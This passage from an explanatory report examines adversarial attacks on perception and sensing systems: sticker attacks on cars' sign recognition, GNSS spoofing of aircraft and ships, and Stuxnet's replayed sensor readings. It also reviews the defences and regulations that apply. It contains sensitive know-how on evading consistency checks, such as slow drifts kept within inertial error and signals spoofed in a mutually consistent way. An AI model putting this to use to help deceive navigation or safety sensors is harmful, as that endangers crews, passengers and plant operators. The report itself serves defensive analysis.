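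Five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations, and the researchers ran each one three times. The car read the sign correctly every time in 28 combinations and missed it every time in the other two, so the overall attack success rate was 6.67%. The average in the original papers, which had mostly transferred attacks from one academic model to another, was 51.6%.

Both successes involved the stop-sign function of the same car. One used Eykholt and colleagues' sticker method, which had an original success rate of 18.9% on unfamiliar models. The attack with the highest original rate, 89.8%, failed in all ten of its combinations. Results on academic models therefore didn't predict which attack would work best on the cars.

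An earlier experiment, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. Whether an attack succeeds or fails on one car, the result is hard to generalise to another. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023, but they counted every car sold by five brands after testing one model from each of four. They also drove at only 5 miles an hour, in sunshine, on the roof of a car park.

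The low success rate provides little evidence about how well an attacker who studies a particular car would do. None of the attacks was adaptive, because the researchers designed them without the cars' software and did not refine them against the cars. They also attacked only cameras, so the test provides no evidence about coordinated attacks on camera and lidar.

### How memory changes the odds

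The researchers displayed a sign to each of the four cars for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the cars still reacted as if the sign were there.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car might recognise the sign. To create a false sign, it has to work only once. If the car has n independent chances and the attack works on each with probability p, the probabilities are

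hiding a real sign: pⁿ

creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In an invented example where a car has ten chances to detect a sign, an attack that works 90% of the time at each chance hides the sign in only 35% of approaches, because it must succeed all ten times. An attack that creates a false sign has to succeed only once, so one that works 10% of the time at each chance succeeds in 65% of approaches. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90%, approximately, to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

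Memory probably doesn't explain all of the cars' resistance. The one car without it withstood all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the car that missed the stop sign had it. Memory protects against brief failures to see a real object, but it can also turn a brief phantom into a lasting one.

### A false position that every satellite supports

A satellite-positioning receiver is a conventional instrument, but spoofing it is a coordinated attack in the full sense. The receiver measures how long the signal from each satellite took to arrive. Multiplied by the speed of light c, this gives an apparent distance

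ρᵢ = ‖x − sᵢ‖ + cb + eᵢ,

where x is the receiver's position, sᵢ the position of satellite i, b the error in the receiver's clock and eᵢ the noise. There are four unknowns, three for position and one for the clock, so four satellites are enough. With more, the receiver can test whether the signals agree, and can often reject a faulty satellite.

If all the signals are false and describe the same wrong position x′ and clock error b′, they agree with each other and the test finds no residual. This is a blind direction like those in the theory of undetectable attacks. Adding more satellites doesn't help if the attacker can imitate them too. Garmin's *GPS Jamming and GPS Spoofing* (2026), a manual from a maker of aircraft instruments, warns that a receiver captured completely and without detection can give misleading guidance for as long as the false signals last. A partly captured receiver behaves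 more as if it were being jammed (its real signals drowned out), which crews notice sooner.

Spoofing has become common in aviation. IATA (2026), the main trade association of the world's airlines, reports that spoofing incidents rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025, and jamming incidents by 67%. These figures count reported incidents, so changes in reporting could explain part of the difference between the two increases. In Europe, for example, airlines no longer have to report jamming that had no effect on safety, but safety analysts want them to report all spoofing.

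Aircraft recordings avoid this problem but don't separate the two kinds of interference. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives a provisional rate of 57.1 losses of satellite signal per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 28.1 in 2021. IATA was still developing a measure for spoofing. On 25 November 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) listed 43 regions of airspace where interference had affected flights in the previous week.

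EASA's July 2026 bulletin, *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations*, describes false terrain warnings that led crews to climb steeply, as well as uncommanded turns. EASA considers spoofing a greater risk than jamming because crews may take longer to notice it, and no cockpit alert distinguishes the two. But it did not find conditions unsafe enough to justify a mandatory directive, and IATA credits redundant systems with keeping flights safe.

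### Which cross-checks have helped

Checks on movement have exposed many false positions. EASA looks for aircraft whose successive positions imply an impossible speed. UKMTO (2025), a British office that monitors shipping safety, flags large commercial ships that appear to exceed 25 knots. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* reports that interference affected about 1,100 ships during the fighting in the Gulf in 2026, and that some appeared to be at airports or over a nuclear power plant. The satellite signals may have agreed with one another at each moment, but the resulting positions contradicted the map or the ships' earlier tracks.

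A more careful attacker could avoid such mistakes. IATA identifies armed forces as the largest source of deliberate interference with civil aviation, and many of the affected airliners and ships were probably bystanders. The senders therefore had little reason to make their signals convincing to a particular crew. Because of this, the fact that these positions were easy to spot is only weak evidence that crews could detect an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

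Inertial sensors provide a better check because they measure acceleration and rotation without any outside signal. From a known starting point, a computer can add up these measurements to estimate the current position. Errors add up as well. In the simplest case, a constant acceleration error a produces a position error of ½at², so an error of 0.001 metres per second squared grows to about 2 metres after a minute and 180 metres after ten. A sudden jump of 5 kilometres would stand out immediately, but a false position that moved away slowly enough could stay within the expected error. (The figures are invented.)

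In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used inertial sensors to protect a system that finds its position by matching lidar scans. The sensors detected false lidar data, including data from a new attack the researchers had designed, and limited the resulting drift in the system's estimated position.

The inertial estimate is useful as a check only if it stays separate from the satellite position. Many aircraft blend the two, and EASA lists errors in these blended positions among the symptoms of spoofing. Other equipment can also depend on satellites in ways that are easy to miss. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* points out that ships use satellite signals to set their clocks and regulate their radar. EASA recommends that certain backup systems not rely on satellites, and that crews check satellite time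 against another clock and position against ground-based radio beacons. UKMTO advises sailors to fix their position by non-electronic means as well.

These incidents show that coordinated false readings occur on a large scale outside the laboratory. A learned system that uses satellite positions could receive the same false data, however well it was trained. But the incidents don't show that anyone could make a car's camera and lidar detect the same nonexistent object. Satellite signals are weak and arrive through one kind of receiver, whereas a camera and a lidar work on different physical principles.

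### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. According to Ralph Langner's analysis *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop to the operators and automatic alarms while pressure in the centrifuges rose.

Erba and colleagues found that replay tends to set off more alarms unless the attacker controls nearly all the readings. Stuxnet avoided this by running inside the industrial controllers that the readings had to pass through.

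A learned detector that received its data from those controllers would have scored a recording of normal operation and probably classified it as normal. It might have detected that the random noise repeated exactly every 21 seconds, but only if its designers had included a check for repetition. Physical watermarking works well against ordinary replay, but it would have been unreliable here because the malicious code ran on the device that would normally add the secret signal. A vibration sensor with its own wiring and computer would have been a better safeguard.

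Stuxnet shows that a well-resourced attacker can feed operators consistent false readings for long enough to damage equipment. How often a learned detector would catch such an attack can't be estimated from this case, because the plant is not known to have had one. Nor can the frequency of such attacks be estimated from a single case.

### What official documents ask for

None of the four main official documents on these risks requires a mathematical certificate or a test in which an attacker alters several sensors in a mutually consistent way.

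The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, NIST AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues, is a voluntary reference. It lists adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the main defences that have proved resilient against altered inputs. All three reduce accuracy and require more computation, and the taxonomy calls it an open problem to build a model that is both accurate and resistant. A developer could follow its advice without testing a coordinated attack or computing a certificate.

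Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This wording is broad enough to include coordinated attacks, but the article doesn't mention them, prescribe a test or require a certified radius. It also lists redundancy as a way to achieve robustness, but redundancy helps against an attacker only if there are some redundant inputs the attacker can't manipulate.

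The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, which include safety components in water supply. A detector that serves only cybersecurity doesn't count as a safety component, so the Act may not cover some anomaly detectors that protect a plant. For AI in certain products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, but the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes future AI rules under the separate laws for those vehicles.

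For cars, the more immediate documents are ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155. ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for cybersecurity engineering published in 2021, requires manufacturers to analyse threats, set security goals and check that the finished design meets them, but it prescribes no particular technology. A manufacturer that identified a coordinated attack on camera and lidar as a serious risk would have to address it, but the standard doesn't require manufacturers to consider that specific attack or to provide a proof about the model.

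UN Regulation 155 is binding in the countries that apply it, including those of the EU. Before a new type of vehicle can go on sale there, the manufacturer must assess the risks and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of its security measures, and the authorities must test a sample of those measures. The regulation also requires a "certificate of compliance", valid for up to three years, for the manufacturer's system for managing cybersecurity. This certificate does not show how a learned model will respond to an altered input.

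The regulation comes closest to covering coordinated attacks in its list of threats, which includes false satellite-positioning messages and Sybil attacks (one attacker pretending to be many vehicles). Manufacturers have to consider both, but the regulation sets no standard test for either and doesn't mention phantom objects that produce consistent camera and lidar readings.

The messages in a Sybil attack can support one another, for example by all reporting the same traffic jam. Medam (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, points out that digital signatures don't prevent this, because a compromised vehicle can sign false messages. Medam proposes comparing the messages with what the receiving car's own lidar, radar and cameras detect, but has not yet tested the design, even in simulation.
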